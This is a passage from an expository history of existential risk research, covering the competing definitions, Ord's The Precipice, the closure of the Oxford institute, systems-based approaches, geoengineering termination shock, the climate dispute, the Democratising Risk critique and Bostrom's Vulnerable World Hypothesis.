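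Bostrom himself thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change the total risk of existential catastrophe, for better or worse, by enough to outweigh the direct benefit of saving them. If so, the same is true of almost any large undertaking, and somebody has to know whether each one raises or lowers the risk. Multiplying by 10⁵² gives a reason to care about the future, but choosing between two projects still requires ordinary evidence about what they do.

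### Technological maturity

The 2013 paper replaced Bostrom's four classes from 2002 ("bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers") with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, because it never recovers from a collapse, levels off too early, or keeps collapsing and recovering. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of what was possible. Bostrom's example is a world of wealthy, capable machines with no consciousness, in which nobody is left to enjoy anything. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.

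The names and definitions of the new classes do not mention posthumans, but the idea remains in Bostrom's argument. He expected a technologically mature civilisation to be able to settle space with self-copying probes, redesign human biology and run human minds on computers. He added that permanently closing off such changes to human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

Bostrom explains in a note that a civilisation does not have to use these technologies to count as mature, as long as it could develop and deploy them quickly if it chose to. Cremer and Kemp's billion-year society would therefore avoid permanent stagnation if it acquired these capabilities, even if it never used them. It might still count as a flawed realisation if a quiet life on Earth is worth only a small part of what the society could have achieved.

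Bostrom also denied that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one. But in the same paper he called the other three classes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. This supports Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the billion-year society more than the definition alone does.

Bostrom argued against settling down by comparing humanity to a rocket. A rocket is stable on the launch pad and in space, but not in mid-air, where it is burning its fuel. If it used just enough fuel to hover, it would stay up longer but still crash. Bostrom thought humanity was in mid-air and should look for a sustainable path to maturity rather than a sustainable way of staying where it is. The comparison works only if the rocket cannot land safely, and anyone who hopes for the billion-year society thinks it can.

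### One tyranny, several definitions

Permanence is essential to Bostrom's definition, which covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested it on cases of world dictatorship. In one, a regime uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, but under Bostrom's definition it is the regime's takeover. That seems right, because humanity had lost its chance of a good future long before the volcano erupted.

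Bostrom's definition works less well for a regime that people might escape. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 95% chance of lasting forever, but it collapses after three hundred years and humanity recovers completely. Under his definition, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent. His diagram of risks also places an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential category. Yet for three centuries nobody could have known whether they were living through an existential catastrophe, and before the takeover people had strong reason to prevent it as if it were one.

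Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". If the future has an expected value of 80 before a dictatorship takes over, the regime has a 5% chance of collapsing, and a future under permanent dictatorship is worth nothing, the takeover reduces the expected value to 0.05 × 80 = 4. Because this is a 95% loss, the takeover is an existential catastrophe when it happens, whatever comes later. If the regime collapses, the value returns to 80. They call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. If the last chance of escape disappears instead, the value falls from 4 to zero, which is a second existential catastrophe.

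Ord's 2020 book for general readers, *The Precipice*, instead defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Whether the temporary tyranny qualifies depends on what "potential" means. If it means the best future that people could still reach, they never lost it, because a way out remained. But they lost nearly all of it at the takeover if potential also depends on how likely they were to reach that future. Ord deliberately did not specify how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves argues that, on the best understanding of the word, a definition based on potential is equivalent to one based on expected value.

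| Definition | Tyranny that collapses after 300 years, against the odds | Inescapable tyranny that a supervolcano ends |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | No catastrophe | The eruption is the catastrophe |
| Bostrom, 2013 | No catastrophe | The takeover is |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | The takeover is | The takeover is |
| Ord, 2020 | Depends on the meaning of "potential" | The takeover is |

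Expected value requires probabilities, and people can disagree about whose to use. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If the probabilities are based on the public's evidence, the expected value of the future falls sharply when the public learns the truth. A simple version of the definition would then count the discovery as an existential catastrophe, even though the dictatorship was already permanent. Greaves would rather count only the losses an event causes, which would make the takeover the catastrophe rather than its discovery.

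The later definitions treat the billion-year society differently from Bostrom's. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever people care about and want in the world. Someone who thinks that a technological future would be a thousand times better, and that humanity has a fair chance of reaching it, must still call permanent renunciation a catastrophe, but someone who thinks it would be no better need not. The definition itself no longer includes a preference for advanced technology, which now depends on the values of whoever applies it. Cremer and Kemp regard the newer definitions as more abstract versions of much the same idea. That is true for a researcher who shares Bostrom's values, but people with other values can now use the term without accepting his.

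### The Precipice

Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, two weeks before Britain's first pandemic lockdown. The Future of Life Institute (2020), introducing a podcast episode of the same name, described the book as a new cornerstone text of the field. According to Sandberg, the British prime minister soon quoted it in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that human power has grown much faster than human wisdom. In the twentieth century, people gained the ability to destroy themselves, but not the maturity, coordination or foresight to avoid mistakes they could never recover from. He thinks this cannot last, and that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its long-term potential. He is hopeful because people cause the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them.

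Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six for the next hundred years and about one in a hundred for the twentieth century. The one-in-six figure appears in the headline of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe* (2020).

Other estimates are fairly close, although they measure different things. Leslie and Bostrom had earlier given figures of at least 30% and 25%. In 2008, the Oxford institute asked participants at a meeting to estimate the chance that humans would be extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 19%. Bostrom warned that the poll was informal and that the participants might not represent experts in general. People who attend a meeting about catastrophe are also probably more worried than most. Bostrom also cites the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, which used a 0.1% chance of extinction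 each year, or 9.5% over a century, as an assumption in its calculations rather than a measured value.

These figures are estimates rather than measurements, and they are not independent, since many of the people who gave them had read one another's work. The difference between 10% and 20% should carry very little weight. The figures do show that transhumanists were not the only people who took extinction seriously.

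If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would survive only five more centuries on average. With eight billion people alive at a time, each living for a hundred years, that is about 40 billion lives, a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁶ in Bostrom's cautious estimate. Like the argument in *Astronomical Waste*, Ord's works only if the risk later falls to a very low level, so his call to end the present period of rising risk is essential to it.

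Bostrom had written in 2013 that to reach safety, humanity would need better knowledge and judgement, a greater ability to solve problems together, more powerful technology, and values that don't become corrupted along the way. He did not claim to know what people should do after that. He wrote that present ideas about what is valuable might be confused, so it makes sense to keep options open for wiser people later. This is a much less demanding reason to prevent extinction than filling a supercluster with minds, and a person with no fixed view about posthumans can accept it. But advanced technology is still a requirement, because Bostrom thinks it gives people more options.

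### The Oxford institute closes

Shortly before the pandemic, the Future of Humanity Institute had about 40 staff. It had outgrown its offices and was getting on badly with the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. Sandberg recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. Much of Open Philanthropy's record grant remained unspent.

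The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other researchers left one by one. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough calls it one of the world's most ambitious and quirky academic institutes.

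In its farewell statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, also attributes the closure to the faculty's decisions. Neither explains why the faculty made them. Sandberg accepts some of the responsibility on the institute's behalf, writing that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics, misjudged several messages to other parts of the university, and kept an informal structure long after the institute had outgrown it.

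The field continued after the institute closed. Bostrom left Oxford and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and members of the Cambridge centre helped write the 2025 survey that counted the field's publications.

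## A rival approach through systems and vulnerability, 2012–2022

Ord accompanied his one-in-six figure with a table of separate estimates for asteroids, engineered pandemics, AI and other risks. Most of the field had studied risks one by one in this way since 2002. From about 2012, other researchers started with the societies that a danger would strike, and asked why one shock spreads across the world while another stops at a border. Beard and Torres call this work the third wave and count themselves part of it.

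### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers had long divided risk into three parts. The hazard is the harmful event, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do damage, and the exposure is the people and systems in its way. Suppose a city has a 10% chance of a strong earthquake this century. A million people live near the fault, and the earthquake would kill 5% of them because their houses are badly built. The expected number of deaths is

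0.10 × 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 5,000

Nobody can prevent the earthquake. But if builders strengthen the houses so that only 0.5% of residents would die, the figure falls to 500. If half the residents move away instead, it falls to 2,500.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, applied the same scheme to the end of humanity:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

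The three were scholars of disaster law and policy at the University of Copenhagen. In their version, a vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems, and exposure is the points where a hazard meets that weakness. In Beard and Torres's example of a supervolcano, the eruption is the hazard, worldwide crop failure is the vulnerability, and the loss of sunlight that connects them is the exposure.

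Earlier researchers had mostly applied the word "existential" to hazards, so only something as violent as an asteroid or a hostile superintelligence qualified. Liu and colleagues argued that a vulnerability or an exposure could also be existential. A society with brittle institutions and few sources of food might collapse after one minor shock, or a long series of them, that a sturdier society would survive. Liu and colleagues made an exception for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, because no institution could reduce the harm.

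Researchers taking this approach drew on the history of collapsed civilisations. Of the historians they cite, Jared Diamond describes collapse as slow and complex, while Niall Ferguson thinks it can come suddenly. Past collapses were regional, and people elsewhere carried on, but Liu and colleagues argue that formerly separate societies have now merged into one.

They sort vulnerabilities by origin, and think that law and policy can do more about those further down this table:

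| Origin | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ontological: part of being human | Bodies need a steady supply of food, water and air |
| Passive: people failed to act | No asteroid defence; little investment in food for a volcanic winter |
| Active: people acted carelessly | The same few staple crops everywhere; security flaws in widely used computer chips |
| Intended: people keep the weakness on purpose | Nuclear missiles ready for launch on a warning that may be false |

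The equation is much less precise than the earthquake calculation. They count public distrust of government as an active vulnerability, but nobody knows what number to enter for it. They also use overlapping terms, classing a centralised electricity grid as a vulnerability but shared global energy markets as an exposure.

Liu and colleagues also warn, independently of the equation, that governments may feel safe while remaining fragile if they defeat one spectacular hazard but leave underlying weaknesses alone. A simple technical fix can make this worse by giving politicians an excuse to avoid costlier reforms. Remedies can also create response risk, the danger caused by trying to reduce another danger. Their example is AI surveillance, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or upset nuclear deterrence by revealing where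 a rival hides its weapons.

### Environmental limits and human limits

Seth Baum (2014), who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, recalls in *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* that one of the first such frameworks came out of a visit to Kyoto in 2012. He and his host, the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh, wanted to combine the study of global catastrophe with the Stockholm Resilience Centre's planetary boundaries framework, which sets limits for processes such as climate change and the flow of nutrients. Past those limits, the Earth's condition might change abruptly.

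Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk Paradigms*, added a boundary for the human system because a boundary in nature doesn't show how badly people would fare if it were crossed. Crossing the human boundary could mean abrupt or irreversible harm, such as a far smaller population, much less development, or extinction.

Their framework rests on two ideas. Resilience is humanity's ability to adapt when global systems change. The "probabilistic threshold" is the range of change over which irreversible loss goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain. If people could almost certainly recover from losing 5% of the world's harvest, and almost certainly could not recover from losing 70%, the threshold would lie across the values in between. (These percentages are invented.)

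Baum and Handoh use phosphorus, which farmers spread as fertiliser, as their worked example. Phosphorus run-off can feed algae that remove the oxygen from lakes and coastal seas, which would be disastrous for fish but might leave most people with enough to eat. A phosphorus shortage could starve people while the lakes recovered. Baum and Handoh wanted researchers to find out whether the ecological disaster would lead to a human one. The answer affects how urgently people need to respect each boundary for their own sake.

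Few researchers have taken up the challenge. Beard and Torres call the framework important but underdeveloped, and *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* finds that the two literatures still tend not to engage with each other. *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* (2022) sets out four scenarios, in which catastrophic risk is high or low and planetary boundaries are kept or broken. Global development targets are unharmed only when risk is low and the boundaries are kept, but the set-up comes close to assuming this result.

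### Systems, spread and failed prevention

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues broke each scenario into three parts: a critical system that people need to survive in anything like their present numbers, a mechanism that spreads the system's failure around the world, and the human failure to prevent or contain it. In the asteroid scenario, the food system fails because dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and people lack the means to deflect the asteroid.

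Critical systems range from physical conditions, such as a tolerable temperature, through cells and organs to food supply and public utilities. Harm can spread through natural processes, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms. Prevention can fail at any level, from one person's bias to a lack of international monitoring.

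The team placed eight scenarios in a grid of systems and spread mechanisms, and found that very different causes can do the same damage. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Comparing the three gives researchers a reason to study food that grows without sunlight, which they might overlook if they studied only asteroids and focused on deflecting them.

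The grid omits the third part, failed prevention, because including it would multiply the scenarios. A pandemic that spreads because nobody paid for veterinary surveillance needs a different remedy from one that starts with a laboratory leak, but the grid puts both in the same squares. This is a serious gap in a classification meant to guide policy. The team hoped researchers from many disciplines would fill it together.

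### Geoengineering that stops

Governments could cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them, while most of the carbon dioxide stays in the air. If the injections stopped, temperatures would climb rapidly towards the level they would have reached without the injections. Climate researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

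People using stratospheric geoengineering to cool the planet would have a strong incentive never to stop, because stopping would cause rapid warming. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) considers what might happen if a war, a pandemic or some other disaster left them unable to continue. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the warming would then strike a population that the first disaster had already weakened.

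A large eruption or a nuclear war would complicate the sequence, since either could add sunlight-blocking material to the stratosphere. Survivors might face several years of cold and failed harvests, then rapid warming as the sky cleared.

Take some invented probabilities for one century. Warming without geoengineering has a 3% chance of causing a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and injections reduce this to zero. A war severe enough to stop the injections has a 10% chance of happening. After such a war, the chance that survivors never recover is 10% in a world without geoengineering, but 50% if termination shock follows. Adding the risks gives

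without injections: 3% + (10% × 10%) = 4%

with injections: 0% + (10% × 50%) = 5%

Suppose that specialists in the world with injections assess each hazard alone. The climate specialist sees a stable temperature and enters zero. The geoengineering specialist finds that the particles do not cause deaths on a large scale and also enters zero. The war specialist uses estimates from a world without geoengineering and enters 1%. Their estimates total 1%, but the real risk is 5%. The other four percentage points come from the interaction between the hazards, which nobody was responsible for studying.

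If only the chance of war changes, to 5%, the risk is 3.5% without injections and 2.5% with them, so geoengineering becomes the safer choice. In *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, published in Scientific American, Baum likewise concludes that whether climate engineering is wise depends on how likely other catastrophes are. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he proposes comparing the chance of catastrophe from climate change alone with the chance of a double catastrophe, but only if the aim is to minimise global catastrophic risk.

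A list-maker could repair the list by adding a row for termination shock or by asking the war specialist to assume that injections are under way. Avin and colleagues include termination shock among their eight scenarios. *What could go wrong?*, an overview of attempts to catalogue global crises, describes a list of 32 environmental crises that includes geoengineering failures. Lists go wrong when their makers estimate each entry in isolation. Someone still has to notice an interaction before adding it, and systems analysis is a way of looking for them.

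Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is unlikely because a few powerful countries with backup equipment could keep injections going through all but the most extreme disasters. To stop them, a war would have to ground every suitable aircraft for months and destroy the means of replacing them. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, a more recent analysis, reports continuing disagreement about how serious and manageable termination shock would be. It lists carbon release from thawing permafrost and the collapse of a major Atlantic current among the possible results.

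In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) asked whether large-scale solar geoengineering could be more dangerous than climate change itself. Luke Kemp, who also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, uses termination shock (the rapid warming that would follow if geoengineering suddenly stopped) as an example of "latent risk", which lies dormant until conditions change. A government that starts injecting aerosols without cutting emissions adds to this risk every year, even if no harm is visible yet.

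### The climate dispute

Systems researchers are less willing than effective altruists to rank climate change low. Beard, Holt and colleagues complained that many people call climate change an imminent threat to humanity but nobody has a way to verify this. They proposed a framework that includes indirect effects, such as damage to food supplies and politics.

Kemp and ten co-authors took this further in "Climate Endgame", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. They argued that scientists had dangerously neglected the worst outcomes, particularly warming of 3°C or more, and put the existing trajectory at 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100. They expected the greatest harm to come through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and worried that a hotter world would recover less easily from other disasters. They proposed an "integrated catastrophe assessment"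 to study these dangers together. The paper is a research agenda and contains no estimate of the probability of extinction.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that scientists should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They agreed that such risks deserve study but denied that researchers had neglected extreme scenarios. They argued that climate research already relied heavily on emissions pathways that had become implausible. Kemp's team answered that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

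Both sides have a point, because they are partly counting different things. Many papers project crop yields or sea levels in 2100 under very high emissions, but far fewer examine how those effects could lead to trade bans, wars and failed states. A lower emissions path also reduces the danger, but it remains uncertain how the climate or governments would respond to 3°C of warming.

The opposing view within the field is that climate change makes other disasters more likely but is unlikely to cause extinction directly. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in 1,000, compared with one in ten for AI. John Halstead, a researcher in effective altruism, wrote in a 2022 report that he struggled to get his estimate of the direct risk of extinction above one in 100,000.

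Ord measures the indirect effect of a risk factor as the difference between the total existential risk now and the total if that factor were as low as it could be. If the total is 16%, and would be 15% without climate change, climate change contributes one percentage point, ten times the direct risk in Ord's table. Climate change can therefore be important even if it is "only" a risk factor.

The two sides disagree about the size of this indirect contribution, and the evidence on it is poor. Halstead also considered the indirect routes and still judged AI and engineered pandemics much more dangerous than warming. Systems researchers can describe how failed harvests might lead to war, but they cannot say how often this would happen. The two sides also use different standards. Kemp's team treats the death of 10% of humanity as a global catastrophe, while longtermists mainly ask whether humanity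 would recover, so warming could easily be a leading danger by the first standard and a minor one by the second.

### Priorities without a posthuman future

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher whose work Beard and Torres discuss, thinks an existential catastrophe would be terrible because of the harm to living people, not the lost future. This view greatly narrows the moral gap between a disaster that kills most people and one that kills everyone.

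She accuses the field of preferring "sexy" risks, which arrive suddenly, fit neatly into one discipline and suit people's flattering ideas about human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion, overfishing and freshwater scarcity, build up slowly through ordinary behaviour. She also lists overpopulation, a weaker example because Paul and Anne Ehrlich's forecasts failed.

Nothing in this approach requires a posthuman goal. Researchers who disagree about humanity's destination can work on the same food system.

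Setting priorities is harder. Liu and colleagues connect existential risk to fishing, internet infrastructure and shaking hands. All of these may matter somewhat, but a government with a limited budget needs to know which matters most. Liu and colleagues accept that the added complexity makes responses harder to frame. Avin and colleagues likewise warn that a measure useful against several dangers does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost and effectiveness and the probability of each danger also matter.

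Beard and Torres describe one alternative to the effective altruists' test of importance. It ranks risks by how widely and for how long they would do harm, how soon they will arrive, and whether civilisation can avoid confronting them. They think these criteria favour climate change over more speculative technologies. But people still have to decide how to weight the criteria, and a researcher who expects powerful AI soon could use them to put AI first.

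### Measuring a fragile world

Some trends that make the world more vulnerable are easy to measure. The number of air passengers rose from two billion a year in 2000 to four billion in 2019, which helps infections spread. Food production increasingly depends on a few crops, companies and exporting countries. When a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the lost trade cost billions of dollars.

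These connections also protect people. A country with a bad harvest can buy grain from one with a good harvest. The complexity researchers Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare this to tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. We can't tell from the number of flights or trade routes how large a shock would make the whole system fail.

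Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) have tried to describe how crises become entangled in what they call a global polycrisis. They separate slow stresses from sudden triggers, and trace how a crisis in one system adds stress to another system or triggers a crisis there. Their framework gives modellers a structure but does not yet provide the numbers they need.

Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) modelled how far yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat would fall if a disaster such as a solar storm or cyberattack disabled electricity and industry worldwide. They estimated losses of 15–37% in the first year, while farmers could still ration their stocks of fuel and fertiliser, and 35–48% once the stocks ran out. Florian Jehn, who also led the survey of the field's publications, modelled trade in the same four crops with colleagues in *Food trade disruption after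 global catastrophes* (2025). In their model, most countries lost at least half of their imports after a nuclear war that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. An industrial breakdown that reduced the global harvest by the same amount disrupted trade less, because the main exporting countries escaped the worst losses.

These results estimate how much food people would lose if the power failed or the soot rose, but not how likely either disaster is or how governments would behave once their imports stopped. A government can still use them to decide how much grain to store, since it needs to know the size of a shortage before it can plan for one.

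## The charge that techno-utopian aims bias the field, 2021–2022

On 28 December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre, two of the field's best-known institutes, posted *Democratising Risk* online. They criticised the field's founding framework, though both wanted more research on extinction and agreed with parts of longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism. They argued that researchers had built one moral view into the field's definitions and methods, where it influenced which dangers they studied and which remedies they recommended.

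Systems researchers had already proposed other methods, but few people used them. In May 2021 Cremer and Kemp counted a combined 1,046 citations for Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013, and 24 for the paper in which Liu and colleagues divided risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. They call the comparison imperfect, and it favours Bostrom because his papers had been available for much longer. The gap is smaller per paper per year, at about 39 citations for Bostrom and 8 for Liu and colleagues.

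### From a definition to a list of dangers

Cremer and Kemp start from the three parts of the techno-utopian approach: total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. They argue that someone who holds all three will regard the loss of a vast technological future as the worst thing that could happen, and will define existential risk accordingly. They find the same emphasis in the later definitions based on "potential" and "expected value". In all these definitions, the tragedy is the loss of future value rather than the suffering of the people who die.

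Under this kind of definition, a famine that kills a billion people doesn't count if the survivors recover, but a machine that nobody has built does count if someone can describe how it might kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp argue that this favours speculative dangers. Plentiful climate data limits what anyone can plausibly claim about warming. There is much less data on superintelligence, so it is easier to tell a complete story that ends in extinction. They warn that a field looking for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction". Ord himself called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", but gave it the highest probability.

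The field's history gives this charge some support. In 2002 Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of existential risks, and nobody has yet built the assemblers this would require. But waiting for data can also be a mistake. Leo Szilard had no data on atomic bombs when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he was right to worry. Researchers also know far more about how AI systems behave than they did in 2021.

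It is also unclear how much of this bias comes from techno-utopian aims. Anyone who gives extinction special weight has to explain how everyone might die, whatever future they hope for. John Leslie, who had no stake in transhumanism, still listed nanotechnology and intelligent machines among the threats. A more distinctive effect of the techno-utopian definition is that it counts permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe.

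Neglectedness is another possible explanation for the emphasis on AI. In the 2010s far more people worked on climate change than on AI safety, so an effective altruist could choose to work on AI while believing that climate change will do more harm. But neglectedness doesn't explain why Ord thinks AI is a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, or why the field overlooked some other neglected dangers. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord concentrates on supervolcanoes, although a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it damaged infrastructure that the whole world relies on.

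Cremer and Kemp would ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given the weaknesses of the societies it hits, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. Ord addresses a similar question with his calculation for risk factors, so the two sides are closer here than they first appear. They still disagree about whether direct risks should come first. Cremer and Kemp think nobody understands human societies well enough to tell which disasters would change humanity's long-term course.

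Defenders reasonably object to the word "utopian". It describes the future these scholars hope for, but not the one they predict. Ord gives humanity a one-in-six chance of catastrophe within a century, and some AI researchers think the odds are much worse.

### Defining potential before protecting it

Ord's definition of an existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential, does not mention technology. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security. People could then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what humanity's potential is.

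Cremer and Kemp argue that this order cannot work. To know whether humanity has reached existential security, someone has to check for remaining threats to its potential. Nobody can identify those threats without knowing what the potential is, but the discussion meant to settle that comes afterwards.

They concede that some threats are clear enough already. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could rule out many futures that people with different values would consider good. If people with each moral view listed what they consider catastrophes, extinction would be on nearly every list and a permanent world dictatorship on most. People can work to prevent both without agreeing about anything else. The circularity matters for outcomes that are on only some of the lists, such as the end of technological progress in the billion-year society.

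People who agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. Slowing biological research might make an engineered pandemic less likely, but a transhumanist would worry about the lost progress, while someone else would see fast progress as the greater danger. Cremer and Kemp point to COVID-19, a much smaller crisis that still led to bitter conflicts over values. Humanity would have to make many such choices on its way to existential security, so it could not postpone the argument about values.

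Cremer and Kemp also doubt that Ord's definition is neutral in practice. The last chapter of *The Precipice* gives a lot of space to settling the stars and going beyond present human biology. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, by which he means a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why agriculture, cities or states should bring humanity closer to its potential, and add that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not object to a long future without industry. A commenter on their forum post about the paper replied that 48.6% of children would die in such a future. That is a good reason to want modern medicine, whether or not one hopes to become posthuman.

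Cremer and Kemp see an advantage in Bostrom's stating his preference for technological maturity explicitly, because readers can notice it and allow for it. Abstract words such as "potential" can hide similar preferences, even from the researcher who uses them. Such words also leave out the thresholds that a risk assessor needs. Two assessors could agree that a disaster would destroy 30% of the future's expected value but disagree about whether it is existential, because nobody has said how large a "large fraction" is.

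### Why stopping is rarely an option

Most existential risk researchers expect the greatest dangers of this century to come from new technologies. Cremer and Kemp attribute the scarcity of discussion about how to stop those technologies to technological determinism, the assumption that technologies will be built whatever societies decide. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom conjectured that if technological development doesn't cease, humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability. A more sophisticated version relies on competition, because a state that refuses a decisive weapon loses to one that builds it. Other researchers simply think that stopping a technology is a poor use of limited time and money. Cremer and Kemp say that each of these views rules out stopping a technology as an option.

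They offer weather modification as a counterexample. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 international convention banned the hostile use of such techniques, and research seems to have declined. The example shows that states can give up a military technology, but it would be more convincing if weather modification had ever seemed likely to give a decisive advantage.

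The field's usual alternative is differential technological development. Cremer and Kemp ask why it should be easier to adjust the speed of many connected technologies around the world than to ban a few. They also ask how anyone could know decades ahead which inventions will be dangerous. One commenter on their forum post called this question "egregious" because the paper doesn't present the case for the policy. Cremer and Kemp replied that they could not answer every counterargument, and that no peer-reviewed evidence justified making the policy a cornerstone of the field.

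Differential development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. There is a reasonable case for the first part, since one foundation can pay for a vaccine that helps even if nobody else cooperates. But a global slowdown needs much the same cooperation as a ban, so anyone who thinks bans are hopeless should have similar doubts about a slowdown.

Cremer and Kemp compare AI with "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a virus more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. Existential risk researchers have often been willing to restrict such work. For AI, Ord's *The Precipice* recommends research on how to build advanced systems that share human values. Cremer and Kemp criticize Ord for not proposing delays, moratoria or democratic control, although he thinks AI is more dangerous than any virus. They find the same advice in *Future Proof*,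 a report that Ord co-wrote for British policymakers. Some researchers have since called for a halt to advanced AI.

One possible explanation is feasibility. Much gain-of-function research depends on public money, and the US government suspended funding for some of it between 2014 and 2017. Companies in several countries pay for AI research themselves and expect large profits, so a government can't stop it just by withholding grants. Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument that this makes restraint impossible. They suspected that AI is treated differently because, unlike gain-of-function research, it is central to the techno-utopian future.

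The comparison is good evidence of a double standard but weaker evidence of its cause. A person might oppose a halt because they think it would fail, because they want what AI could bring, or for both reasons. One could tell these reasons apart by asking whether the person would support a halt that everyone was certain to obey. Cremer and Kemp did not ask the field's researchers this question, and they present their explanation as a suggestion.

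### Surveillance as a remedy

Response risk is the danger that a remedy creates. Cremer and Kemp's main example is a paper in which Bostrom considers what governments might have to do if a new invention made mass destruction easy.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In that world, physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass.

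The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes or settling disputes between states. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He describes four ways it could happen:

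- **Easy nukes:** individuals or small groups gain the power to destroy cities.
- **Safe first strike:** a new weapon gives powerful states a strong reason to attack first.
- **Worse global warming:** many people each gain a little from something that is ruinous when everybody does it.
- **Surprising strangelets:** an experiment or new technology has a disastrous effect that nobody expected.

Bostrom argues that in a world of easy nukes, it would not be enough to make people less violent. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the consequences, there would be about 7,700 such people in the world of 2019. He estimates that halving their number would cut this kind of risk by only 5–10%. The reason is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed could be anything from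 one to 10,000, with each power of ten equally likely. Civilisation is then certain to fall. If half the attackers change their minds, the chance is still

1 − log₁₀(2) ÷ 4 ≈ 92.5%

A government would have to stop nearly all of them. Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyze the recordings and alert "freedom officers", who can send police or a drone. At $140 per person, the system would cost about a trillion dollars a year. Bostrom adds that governments might have to build it in advance, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

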